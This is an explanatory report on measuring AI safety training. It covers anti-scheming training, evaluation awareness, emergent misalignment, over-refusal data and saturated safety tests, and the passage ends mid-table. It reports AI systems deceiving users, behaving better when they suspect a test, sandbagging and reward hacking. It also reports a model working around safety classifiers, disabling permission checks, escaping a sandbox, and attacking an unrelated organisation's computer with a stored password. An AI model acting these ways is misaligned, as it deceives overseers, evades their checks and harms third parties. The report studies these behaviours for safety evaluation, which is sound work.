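OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The researchers measured covert actions as a simpler stand-in for scheming. A model takes a covert action when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

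They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains the procedure:

1. The researchers give the model tasks that it can complete only by secretly breaking a rule, along with a short list of principles. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception.
2. They keep the responses in which the model reasons from the principles and takes no covert action.
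3. They fine-tune the model on these responses with the principles removed from the prompt.
4. They apply reinforcement learning on similar tasks. The reward depends only on what the model does, and never on its reasoning.

The right response to these tasks is to refuse and report the conflict. A model could earn full reward by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that do have an honest solution.

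They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, including tests for sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Other researchers had built these evaluations independently, and the training had covered only one kind of covert action. The last row of the table comes from Chat Deception, a separate OpenAI test that uses conversations resembling real use. A typical failure in that test is falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code.

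| Test | Before | After | Fall in points | Share of failures removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 97% | −3.6 |
| o4-mini, covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 97% | −3.5 |
| Chat Deception | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 | 55% | −1.0 |

o3's rate of bad behaviour fell by 1.5 times as many percentage points as o4-mini's because it started higher. Both rates fell about thirtyfold. Rounding alone means that o3's reduction could be anywhere from 29-fold to 37-fold, and o4-mini's from 25-fold to 35-fold, so these figures don't show that the training worked better on either model.

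The difference in points also depends on how strictly the researchers counted covert actions. They included one only if human readers found clear deceptive intent in the model's reasoning. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser rule might double every rate. The gap between the two models' gains would then also double, from about 4 points to 8, while the thirtyfold reduction would stay the same.

The Chat Deception rate fell the most in percentage points but the least on the other two scales. If its log-odds had shifted about as much as those in the first two rows, the rate would have fallen to about 1.4%. OpenAI cautions that this test uses a different method, so the comparison is loose. OpenAI also does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

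Later training can undo some of the benefit. When the researchers gave the trained o4-mini further reinforcement learning on coding, with over 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training, its rate of covert actions rose by only half a percentage point, from 0.3% to 0.8%, but this nearly tripled the rate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measures of it. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions being in a test without being asked. Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. A model could do well on the second measure without ever mentioning tests unprompted.

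The anti-scheming study counted explicit remarks in the models' reasoning, such as a comment that the task was probably a test of honesty. After training, the share of responses containing such remarks rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Ordinary reinforcement learning for capability also raised the rate in another OpenAI model, from 2% to 20.6%.

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, the researchers edited its reasoning and let it continue from there. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%. Inserting such remarks into reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. This awareness therefore probably explains part of the improvement.

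Spoken awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall in covert actions. It appeared in an extra 2.2% of o3's responses and 4.6% of o4-mini's. If every one of those responses would otherwise have contained a covert action, spoken awareness would account for 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-point fall and 4.6 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point fall. That is a small part of the fall for o3 but more than half of it for o4-mini.

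The possibility that o3 recognises tests without saying so is harder to rule out. Because its measured rate of covert actions is near zero, even a small effect from such awareness would change the ratio considerably. If it prevented a covert action in one of every hundred test responses, o3's rate in situations it does not recognise as tests would be 1.4% instead of 0.4%. The reduction would then be ninefold instead of thirtyfold, although the fall in percentage points would shrink only from 12.6 to 11.6.

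The problem grew with later models. Hobbhahn reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out soon after the study, showed awareness of being tested in 54% of cases on Apollo's strictest measure and 80% on a looser one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. It also cites an experiment that altered a model's internal activations to make it act more as it would in real use, which may be a way to measure the effect without relying on what the model writes.

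### Fine-tuning that makes a model worse

Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, EMERGE, to measure it. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and compared the rates of eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. They left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data.

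In this setting, headroom runs up towards 100%. If r₀ is the rate before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate after, EMERGE calculates

shift = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time.

The division matters most for deception, which was already common. Six of the models started between 46% and 70%, and two Gemma 3 models started at about 40%. The table gives averages over the datasets for five of these eight models.

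| Model | Deception before | Rise in points | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 35.3 | 0.587 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% | 23.7 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 14.1 | 0.334 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% | 27.3 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% | 12.3 | 0.425 |

Gemma-3-12B worsened by the most points, but Ministral worsened by the largest share of its headroom. Gemma-4-31B's rise was about half of Llama's in points, but their normalised shifts are almost equal.

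Models that start at the same rate are easier to compare. Qwen3-32B and Ministral both began at about 57%, so Ministral's much larger rise is larger on any scale. Some of that rise may not reflect a change in honesty, because Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general capability. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the difference between the two models.

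Other behaviours started near zero. Before fine-tuning, no model expressed hostility to humanity in more than 0.6% of its responses, so the raw and normalised shifts are nearly identical and almost any visible change is for the worse. Fine-tuning on the benign control datasets lowered deception by 0.114 on the normalised scale but moved hostility to humanity and abusive content by no more than 0.002, because there was almost none of either to remove.

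The formula also makes improvements from a low start look tiny. If training eliminates the behaviour completely, the score is −r₀/(1 − r₀), the lowest possible value. That is −0.02 for a model that starts at 2% and −2.3 for one that starts at 70%.

A floor effect can also hide harm. Many earlier studies used just eight open-ended questions to detect emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on flawed mathematics both scored 0.00 on average on these questions, but EMERGE recorded a shift of 0.18 in discrimination for the insecure-code models and 0.31 in deception for the flawed-mathematics models.

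Qwen3.8-27B scored almost zero on EMERGE, with an average shift of 0.001, and its overall rate of bad behaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. A ceiling does not explain these small changes, because the model had plenty of room to get worse. The model may be robust, but the training may also have changed too little of it to have much effect. Domingues and colleagues left the original parameters unchanged and trained small added matrices, called LoRA adapters. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, these adapters did not modify the mechanism that passes information between tokens.

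Two of the datasets were meant to teach behaviours that EMERGE measures, hallucination and sycophancy, and Qwen3.8-27B picked up neither. Six of the other models shifted by 0.48 to 0.995 on hallucination. This check is rough, since it used only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy, all on subjects absent from the training data. Gemma-4-31B also barely learned the two behaviours, with shifts of 0.010 and 0.053, but it still became considerably more deceptive. A fairer test of robustness would be to strengthen the training until Qwen3.8-27B learned the intended behaviour, and then measure whether other bad behaviours increased too.

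### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on harmful requests but is useless, so researchers also measure how often models refuse harmless ones.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured how often five models refused 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. They fine-tuned each model on several mixtures of refusals and helpful answers. Among the versions that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts, they selected the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts.

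In the table, separation is the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt minus the log-odds of refusing a harmless one. It measures how well a model tells the two apart, regardless of how readily it refuses in general.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 86.2% → 92.3% | 19.4% → 16.5% | 3.3 → 4.1 |
| Fanar | 74.7% → 90.0% | 28.8% → 14.0% | 2.0 → 4.0 |
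| Llama | 79.6% → 92.8% | 10.6% → 22.0% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 71.1% → 92.8% | 9.5% → 22.6% | 3.2 → 3.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.9% → 92.4% | 8.3% → 18.6% | 3.2 → 4.0 |

Fanar and ALLaM started with the most over-refusal and improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. The other three started with little over-refusal. They also improved on harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless ones each rose by 10 to 13 points.

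The selection rule creates some of this pattern. It brings every model to between 90% and 93% on harmful prompts, so a model that starts lower has to gain more. Separation is a better measure of what the models learned. It doubled for Fanar but hardly changed for Llama, which mostly became more likely to refuse any prompt.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of requests and Qwen 7B behaves in everyday use as it did on the test, then out of every 100,000 requests, the trained version would refuse about 225 more harmful ones and 10,200 more harmless ones. Failing to refuse a harmful prompt also doesn't always lead to harm. Of 44 such responses examined by human reviewers, 25 gave harmful help, and the rest were partial refusals, safe redirections or confused answers.

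A model's starting refusal rates do not determine what further training will do. After fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen 3B had almost the same refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Llama's refusal rates rose to 96.2% on harmful prompts and 31.3% on harmless ones, while Qwen 3B's fell to 86.1% and 17.9%. Since the rates moved in opposite directions, no change of scale can remove the difference. It might still be due to chance, because each result comes from a single run. Under another version of this training, two Llama runs with differently ordered data files refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts.

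### Over-refusal at the ceiling

Over-refusal can keep changing after a model's refusal rate on harmful requests reaches its ceiling. When Zbib and colleagues trained models on refusals alone, refusal of harmful prompts levelled off within a few steps, but over-refusal kept climbing. It passed 80% by step 10 in three of the models and by step 30 in both Qwen models.

Much of this happens because the same change in log-odds moves a percentage less when it is near 0% or 100% than when it is near 50%. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, and training raises the log-odds of refusal by 2 on both. Refusal of harmful prompts rises by less than 2 points, to 99.7%, while refusal of harmless prompts rises to 45%. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would think training had almost stopped having an effect.

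Safety training can make models refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to transfer between prompts with similar gradients. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) is worded like a violent request, and the models' gradients for such prompts were much like those for truly harmful ones throughout safety training.

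The tendency to refuse can spread to ordinary questions before anyone sees the model refuse one. In one of their training runs, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10%. A model that always gives its most probable response would still answer the question, so its measured refusal rate would stay at zero.

Their remedy adds a stage before safety training that trains the model's middle layers to represent harmful prompts differently from harmless prompts that only sound harmful. The table compares ordinary safety training with the same training after the extra stage. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a test whose prompts were not used in the extra stage.

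| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 28% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 66% → 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% → 91% | 41% → 15% |

The two larger models were already near the ceiling on harmful prompts and improved only on over-refusal. The smallest model had room to improve on both measures and did so. The extra stage had a downside, since an AI judge preferred the larger models' answers to those of the ordinary versions only about 46% of the time.

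More training on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers can also reduce over-refusal. In one of Zbib and colleagues' runs, ALLaM's over-refusal fell from 39.9% to 19.5% between steps 50 and 200, while its refusal of harmful prompts stayed above 92%. But raising the target for refusing harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased over-refusal by 7.8 to 23.4 points, and no tested version of Fanar reached 95%.

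Comparing finished models can hide this trade-off. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Models differ both in how readily they refuse and in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Differences in how well they distinguish them can mask the trade-off that appears when a developer makes a single model more cautious.

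### The same training in another script

Zbib and colleagues trained their models to refuse harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. They also tested them on Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals.

| Model | Harmful Arabizi prompts refused | Harmless Arabizi prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 70.0% → 74.8% | 45.0% → 43.3% |
| Fanar | 43.8% → 53.3% | 3.3% → 2.5% |
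| Llama | 83.8% → 88.6% | 49.6% → 57.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 22.9% → 34.8% | 14.6% → 19.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 30.0% → 43.3% | 8.3% → 11.2% |

Every model except Llama had more headroom on harmful prompts in Arabizi than on the main test, but all five gained less in Arabizi. Qwen 3B, for example, closed 75% of its headroom on the main test and 15% in Arabizi. The gains were probably smaller because the training carried over only partly to a different script. Zbib and colleagues did not train on Arabizi refusals, so they could not confirm this.

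The two tests also used different prompts. The automatic judge was less reliable in Arabizi, where it matched human labels on 77.5% of responses, compared with 88.7% across the whole audit. The Arabizi prompts were synthetic, and human reviewers rated only 22 of a sample of 30 as natural or mostly natural.

### Rewarding safe help

Developers can also reward models for being both safe and helpful, rather than for refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward equal to safety multiplied by helpfulness, each scored from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The response to a dangerous request with the highest reward is therefore to refuse, explain why, and offer a safe alternative.

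They compared this with ordinary refusal training on otherwise matched models. On clearly malicious requests, safety stayed about the same, but the helpfulness of the safe responses rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, so a model that correctly refuses every time can become much more helpful but no safer. Safety did improve on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, where refusal training works less well because the user's intent is unclear.

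A failure rate also counts every failure equally, however harmful it is. On prompts related to biological risks, Yuan and colleagues graded how much harm each unsafe response could do. They graded 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had received the new training. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the matched models showed a similar shift towards milder failures on a broader set of prompts.

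## What a gain means when a model is already near the limit

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. The gain is only 1.5 percentage points, but the failure rate fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, so the newer model failed less than half as often.

### Counting points or counting failures

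The gain in points shows how many harmful responses an update prevents, which is about 15 for every thousand harmful requests here. If one request in a thousand is harmful, that is about 15 per million requests overall. The share of failures removed, 55%, does not depend on how common harmful requests are. It matters more to a team that investigates every failure, because its caseload would fall by more than half.

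Even with scores near the limit, either model may eventually comply with a user who keeps rephrasing a harmful request. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, this would take an average of 37 attempts with Opus 4 and 81 with Opus 4.1.

The halving is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic gives margins of error of 0.43 percentage points for Opus 4 and 0.29 for Opus 4.1. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, Opus 4.1 had between 40% and 66% fewer failures. Relative changes can be meaningless when failures are even rarer. Opus 4 refused 0.05% of harmless requests and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08%. That is a relative increase of 60%, but each margin of error is larger than the difference.

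The comparison cannot show which part of the training helped. Opus 4.1 also reasons and follows instructions better than Opus 4, and either improvement might make a model better at recognising harmful requests. To measure the effect of one intervention, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model that differ only in that intervention, and test both on the same prompts.

Other tests gave different results. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 in simulated conversations. The models did not differ significantly in how often they attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario, and Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking.

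Whether the next update looks larger or smaller than the previous one depends on how the gain is described. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 compares it with Opus 4.1 in six languages. The share of harmless responses rose from 99.14% to 99.78%. This gain of 0.64 percentage points was less than half the previous gain of 1.49, but it removed 74% of the failures instead of 55%.

### What zero failures shows

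A model that passes every prompt on a safety test may still fail sometimes in use. Suppose that it fails each prompt independently with probability p. The largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score follows in three steps:

1. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
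3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After no failures in 600 trials, the bound is 0.5%, or about 5,000 failures per million requests. After none in 3,000, it is 0.1%, or about 1,000 per million. A developer who wanted a bound of one failure per million would need about three million trials without a failure.

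The true failure rate could be far below the upper bound, or even zero. A perfect score is also weak evidence that one model is safer than another. Suppose two equally safe models each take a test of 600 prompts and produce three failures between them. There is a 25% chance that all three come from the same model, leaving the other with a perfect score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to extract useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions. The attacker failed on all of them. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its success rate at 3%, or 30,000 per million. Each trial was a whole attempt by a trained attacker, so the bound applies to determined attacks and not to ordinary requests.

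Some failures are too rare for a test of 3,000 trials to catch reliably. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks disabled. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A behaviour at exactly that rate would appear about 100 times in a million responses, but a test with 3,000 trials would miss it 74% of the time.

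### Related prompts and repeated attempts

The rule of three assumes independent trials. If a developer writes 300 requests and produces ten versions of each, the 3,000 results may contain much less information than results from 3,000 unrelated requests. If all ten versions of a request always give the same result, the test has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

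For cases in between, researchers often use the approximation

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same request. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 545, and the bound is about 5,500 failures per million.

In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about violent extremism, Opus 4.5 had no failures, while Opus 4.1 failed 13% of the time, with a margin of error of 7 points. The full set of tests had 93 cases in ten risk areas, and the researchers ran each case ten times, so an average area would have about nine cases and 90 conversations. The 7-point margin is about what 90 independent conversations would give.

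If the conversations were independent, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 would be 3.3%. If the result depended only on the case, there would be nine independent trials and the bound would be 28%. A model with a 13% failure rate would then pass all nine cases 29% of the time, so even the improvement over Opus 4.1 would be uncertain. The right bound is probably between these two, since a model's responses to the same case usually vary somewhat.

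Repeating a prompt is still worthwhile, because a single attempt per prompt cannot distinguish a model that always fails on a few prompts from one that occasionally fails on any prompt. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. With ten attempts per prompt, the developer would see at least one failure on 1% of prompts for model A and 9.6% for model B. With 100 attempts, this would be 1% for model A and 63% for model B.

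Model B is more dangerous when a user can retry any request, while Model A is more dangerous if the prompts it fails on are common in everyday use. Repeating the same prompts helps testers find Model B's weakness, but they can find Model A's only by trying new prompts.

### How Anthropic's safety tests became saturated

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said its standard tests of harmful and harmless requests were nearing saturation, even though it had added more languages. It planned to write harder cases.

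Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes the result. The researchers generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 subjects, or 140,000 in total, compared with about 6,000 handwritten prompts in the standard tests. They made the harmful prompts less explicit about their purpose and added long justifications or academic framing to the harmless ones.

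The new harmful prompts were hardly more difficult. Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.18% of them, compared with 99.11% of the standard English prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell only from 98.60% to 98.40%. Disguising a request's purpose in this way therefore created little headroom.

On the harmless prompts, however, the models ranked in the opposite order. The table shows the share of harmless requests each model refused. Both columns cover only English, because Anthropic did not run the harder test in other languages.

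| Model | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |

Sonnet 4.5 seemed to almost never over-refuse on the standard test, but it over-refused the most on the harder one. Anthropic found that it often treated a detailed explanation as an attempt to make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it refused to list symptoms of chemical exposure for a medical student who had described an upcoming presentation at length, while Opus 4.6 answered.

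No change of scale could produce this reversal, which suggests that the two tests partly measure different things. This is because the harder test depends on how a model reacts to long justifications. The tests also covered slightly different subjects, as the harder one left out high-yield explosives, on which Opus 4.6 was unusually cautious. The harder test gave Sonnet 4.5 plenty of room to improve but left almost none for Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was about to release.

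Large tests near the ceiling can also make trivial differences statistically significant. Opus 4.5 scored 99.28% on the harder harmful prompts, 0.10 points above Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reports that the difference was significant. Its reviewers read the responses and found no meaningful difference in safety. The significance may also be overstated, because the test contained several versions of the same prompts. If each prompt had ten versions whose results had a correlation of 0.5, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors instead of 3.5.

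Changes to a test can also look like changes in a model. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's November results and 0.83% in its February results. The model was the same, but Anthropic had added prompts and a language to the test. A developer can compare models fairly only by running them on the same version of a test, as Anthropic does within each system card.

### Saturation in tests of dangerous abilities

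It is good news if a model refuses almost every harmful request on a test, though it may not refuse other harmful requests. If a model completes almost every task on a test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, the developer learns that the model is capable but not how capable it is.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the model was close to saturating the company's tests of hacking ability. Anthropic concluded that these tests could no longer track progress or give meaningful information about future models.

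Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research had a similar problem. The company could easily rule out a dangerous level of ability in models that scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that the model could replace an entry-level remote researcher if it used tools that existed or were expected soon, but some thought that it might if it had sufficiently powerful tools.

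The September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1 included simulated influence campaigns. A version of the model without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated.

That is a fair description of the evidence, since persuading a simulated person may be easier than persuading a real one. But a saturated test cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the cautious response is for the developer to apply the safeguards for the higher tier until a better test rules that ability out.

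### A regression near the ceiling

The standard tests can still detect when a model gets worse. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Claude Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of harmful requests, and Fable 5.1 did so for 94.67%. That drop of 2.3 points raised the failure rate by 74%, from 3.06% to 5.33%.

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Claude Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded these responses strictly so that it could see more kinds of possible failure. Strict grading creates headroom without new prompts, but it also means that many of the recorded failures may do little harm.

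The difference disappeared when the models were given the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer product, with Fable 5.1 scoring 99.53% and Fable 5 scoring 99.54%. The ceiling does not fully explain this. If the log-odds had fallen by as much as they did without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 99.2%, failing on 0.8% of requests instead of 0.47%. The system prompt therefore seems to have corrected much of the regression for these requests. Businesses that use the model without such a prompt do not get this correction, though they may benefit from other safeguards that the tests left out.

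In longer conversations, the model performed about as well as its predecessor overall but worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It refused a smaller share of harmless requests than its predecessor did, and 0% of them without a system prompt. Training may have made the model answer more requests of every kind, but a test with so few refusals of harmless requests cannot measure that shift well.

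### Comparing rates of sandbox violations

During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. One incident is not enough to estimate how often a model does this, so a developer would need to count violations over many scenarios. Suppose model C uses credentials or files from outside a sandbox in 39% of scenarios, model D in 3.3% and model E in 3.1%.

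The difference between models C and E is 36 points, or 92% fewer violations. A few dozen independent scenarios would be enough to detect it. Its cause would be much harder to identify if the models differed in many ways, and evaluation awareness could account for some of the improvement.

The 0.2-point difference between models D and E is too small to rank them. With 1,000 independent scenarios per model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 1.7 points in favour of model E to 1.3 points in favour of model D. Detecting a real difference of this size with 80% power would take about 121,000 scenarios per model, or roughly half as many if both models were tested on the same scenarios and their results had a correlation of 0.5.

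With 1,000 scenarios per model, the similar rates would still rule out the possibility that model E commits twice as many violations as model D in this sandbox. They would not show that the two models commit the same kinds of violation, or equally serious ones.

### How to interpret a flat result

When a score hardly changes after training, the training may have had no effect, the score may already have been too close to the maximum to rise much, the test items may be faulty, or the model may have changed in ways the test does not measure.

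- **Could the test have shown a gain?** If even a perfect score would not count as a significant improvement, a flat result is no evidence that the training failed.
- **Are the remaining failures real?** Reading them may show that the answer key is wrong or the grading too strict. Many of Fable 5.1's recorded failures on drug questions actively discouraged drug use.
- **Did the same prompts fail before and after?** A model that fixes 20 failures and creates 20 new ones has changed, even though its score has not, unless a repeat test of the original model shows just as many changes.
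- **Did results change on other tests?** These should include harder versions of the same task and tests of different behaviour.

The developer can conclude that training did little to the tested behaviour if the test had sound items and enough headroom, and the interval around the measured change excludes any effect large enough to matter. A wide interval that includes zero does not support that conclusion.

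Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were both nearly perfect in every language on the standard test of harmful requests. But when Anthropic's reviewers compared them on about 700 ambiguous requests, each model was more cautious than the other on some requests. Opus 4.6 refused to say which groups would suffer the fastest effects from a nerve agent in public places, while Opus 4.5 treated this as a question about emergency medicine and answered. When asked about machining a part related to firearms, Opus 4.5 immediately mentioned the connection to firearms, while Opus 4.6 began with general advice on milling aluminium.

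Over-refusal is an even clearer example. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the rate of refusing harmless requests rose slightly on the standard test in English, from 0.22% to 0.37%, but fell about twentyfold on the harder test, from 0.83% to 0.04%. A developer who ran only the standard test would have missed this improvement.

### Is it reassuring to pass a saturated safety test?

A near-perfect score is somewhat reassuring. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to more than 99% of tens of thousands of harmful prompts, including many with a disguised purpose, so users are unlikely to get harmful help just by asking. A model that failed such a test would be unsafe. The test can also detect damage from later training, as it did with Fable 5.1.

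The main argument against relying on the score is that the test leaves things out. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises should have had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured them.

One of the models was an early version of Opus 4.6. After accidentally making its assigned target unreachable, it tried eight times to abandon the task but had no way to do so. It then found another organisation's computer, used a password stored there to gain administrator access, and viewed one person's private information. In its reasoning, the model hardly ever considered that the computer might belong to an unrelated third party.

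Nobody in this incident had asked the model to attack a real organisation. A test of harmful requests measures whether a model recognises bad intentions in a user, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the model notices when it has left an exercise. Incidents also influenced Anthropic's risk assessment more than the models' refusal scores did. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

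METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR calls the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can test a company's reasoning but adds little new evidence of how its models behave. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

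Anthropic based its argument that Opus 4.6 posed a limited risk of sabotage on the model's good behaviour, its limited capabilities, and the monitoring and security measures that restricted its opportunities. To the extent that limited capabilities keep the risk low, the risk can grow as models become more capable, even while their scores on safety tests stay above 99%.

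## How to estimate whether a gain depends on the baseline

Noise in the baseline, improvements that any training would bring, or the shape of the scale can make a model seem to gain more where it starts low. A single experiment can separate these from a real difference in the effect of training, but the developer has to plan it before training begins.

### Decisions to make in advance

The developer should choose between points and log-odds before seeing any results, because the choice of scale can often make a dependence on the baseline appear or disappear. Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, tell medical researchers to name their method of analysis in the trial protocol, because it is wrong to choose whichever method gives the more significant result.

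The developer should also fix the test questions and the way their scores are averaged. Liang and colleagues used two summaries of the same results to rank nine ways of training one Qwen model. One averaged six benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, and the other gave equal weight to mathematics, logic and science. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, and a different method came first in each.

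In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) set targets before using reinforcement learning on a model they had fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The model became 9.1 points more likely to obey an instruction to think in English, which they reported as a real improvement that fell short of their target.

### The design

1. Draw several rollouts per prompt from the original model, and use them only to sort the prompts into baseline groups.
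2. Draw a second set from the original model, and use it only to measure each group's baseline.
3. Train several copies of the model on the data under study and an equal number of control copies on neutral data. Give each trained copy and its control the same random seed, and change the seed from pair to pair.
4. Test every copy on the same prompts with the same settings.
5. In each baseline group, subtract the control's score from the trained copy's score, then compare the groups on the chosen scale.

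The neutral data should match the real data in amount, length and format, and differ only in the content under study. For example, if both kinds of training teach the model to finish its answers, that improvement cancels out when the two are compared. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models towards each of two opposing values and uses an even mixture of the two as the neutral case. In reinforcement learning, the control can receive random rewards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that real rewards cut the share of answers that lacked the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards made little difference.

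A developer who studies only hard prompts must select the control's prompts the same way. In simulations by Beggs and colleagues without a control group, keeping only the cases that started above average raised the false-positive rate above 90%.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 900 prompts, and the original model's true pass rates on them are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The developer draws 8 rollouts per prompt and sorts the prompts into a low group (0 to 2 successes), a middle group (3 to 5) and a high group (6 to 8), with about 300 prompts in each. The scores are as follows.

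| Group | Sorting rollouts | Separate baseline | After neutral training | After the training under study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.5% | 20% | 26% | 39% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 54% | 68% |
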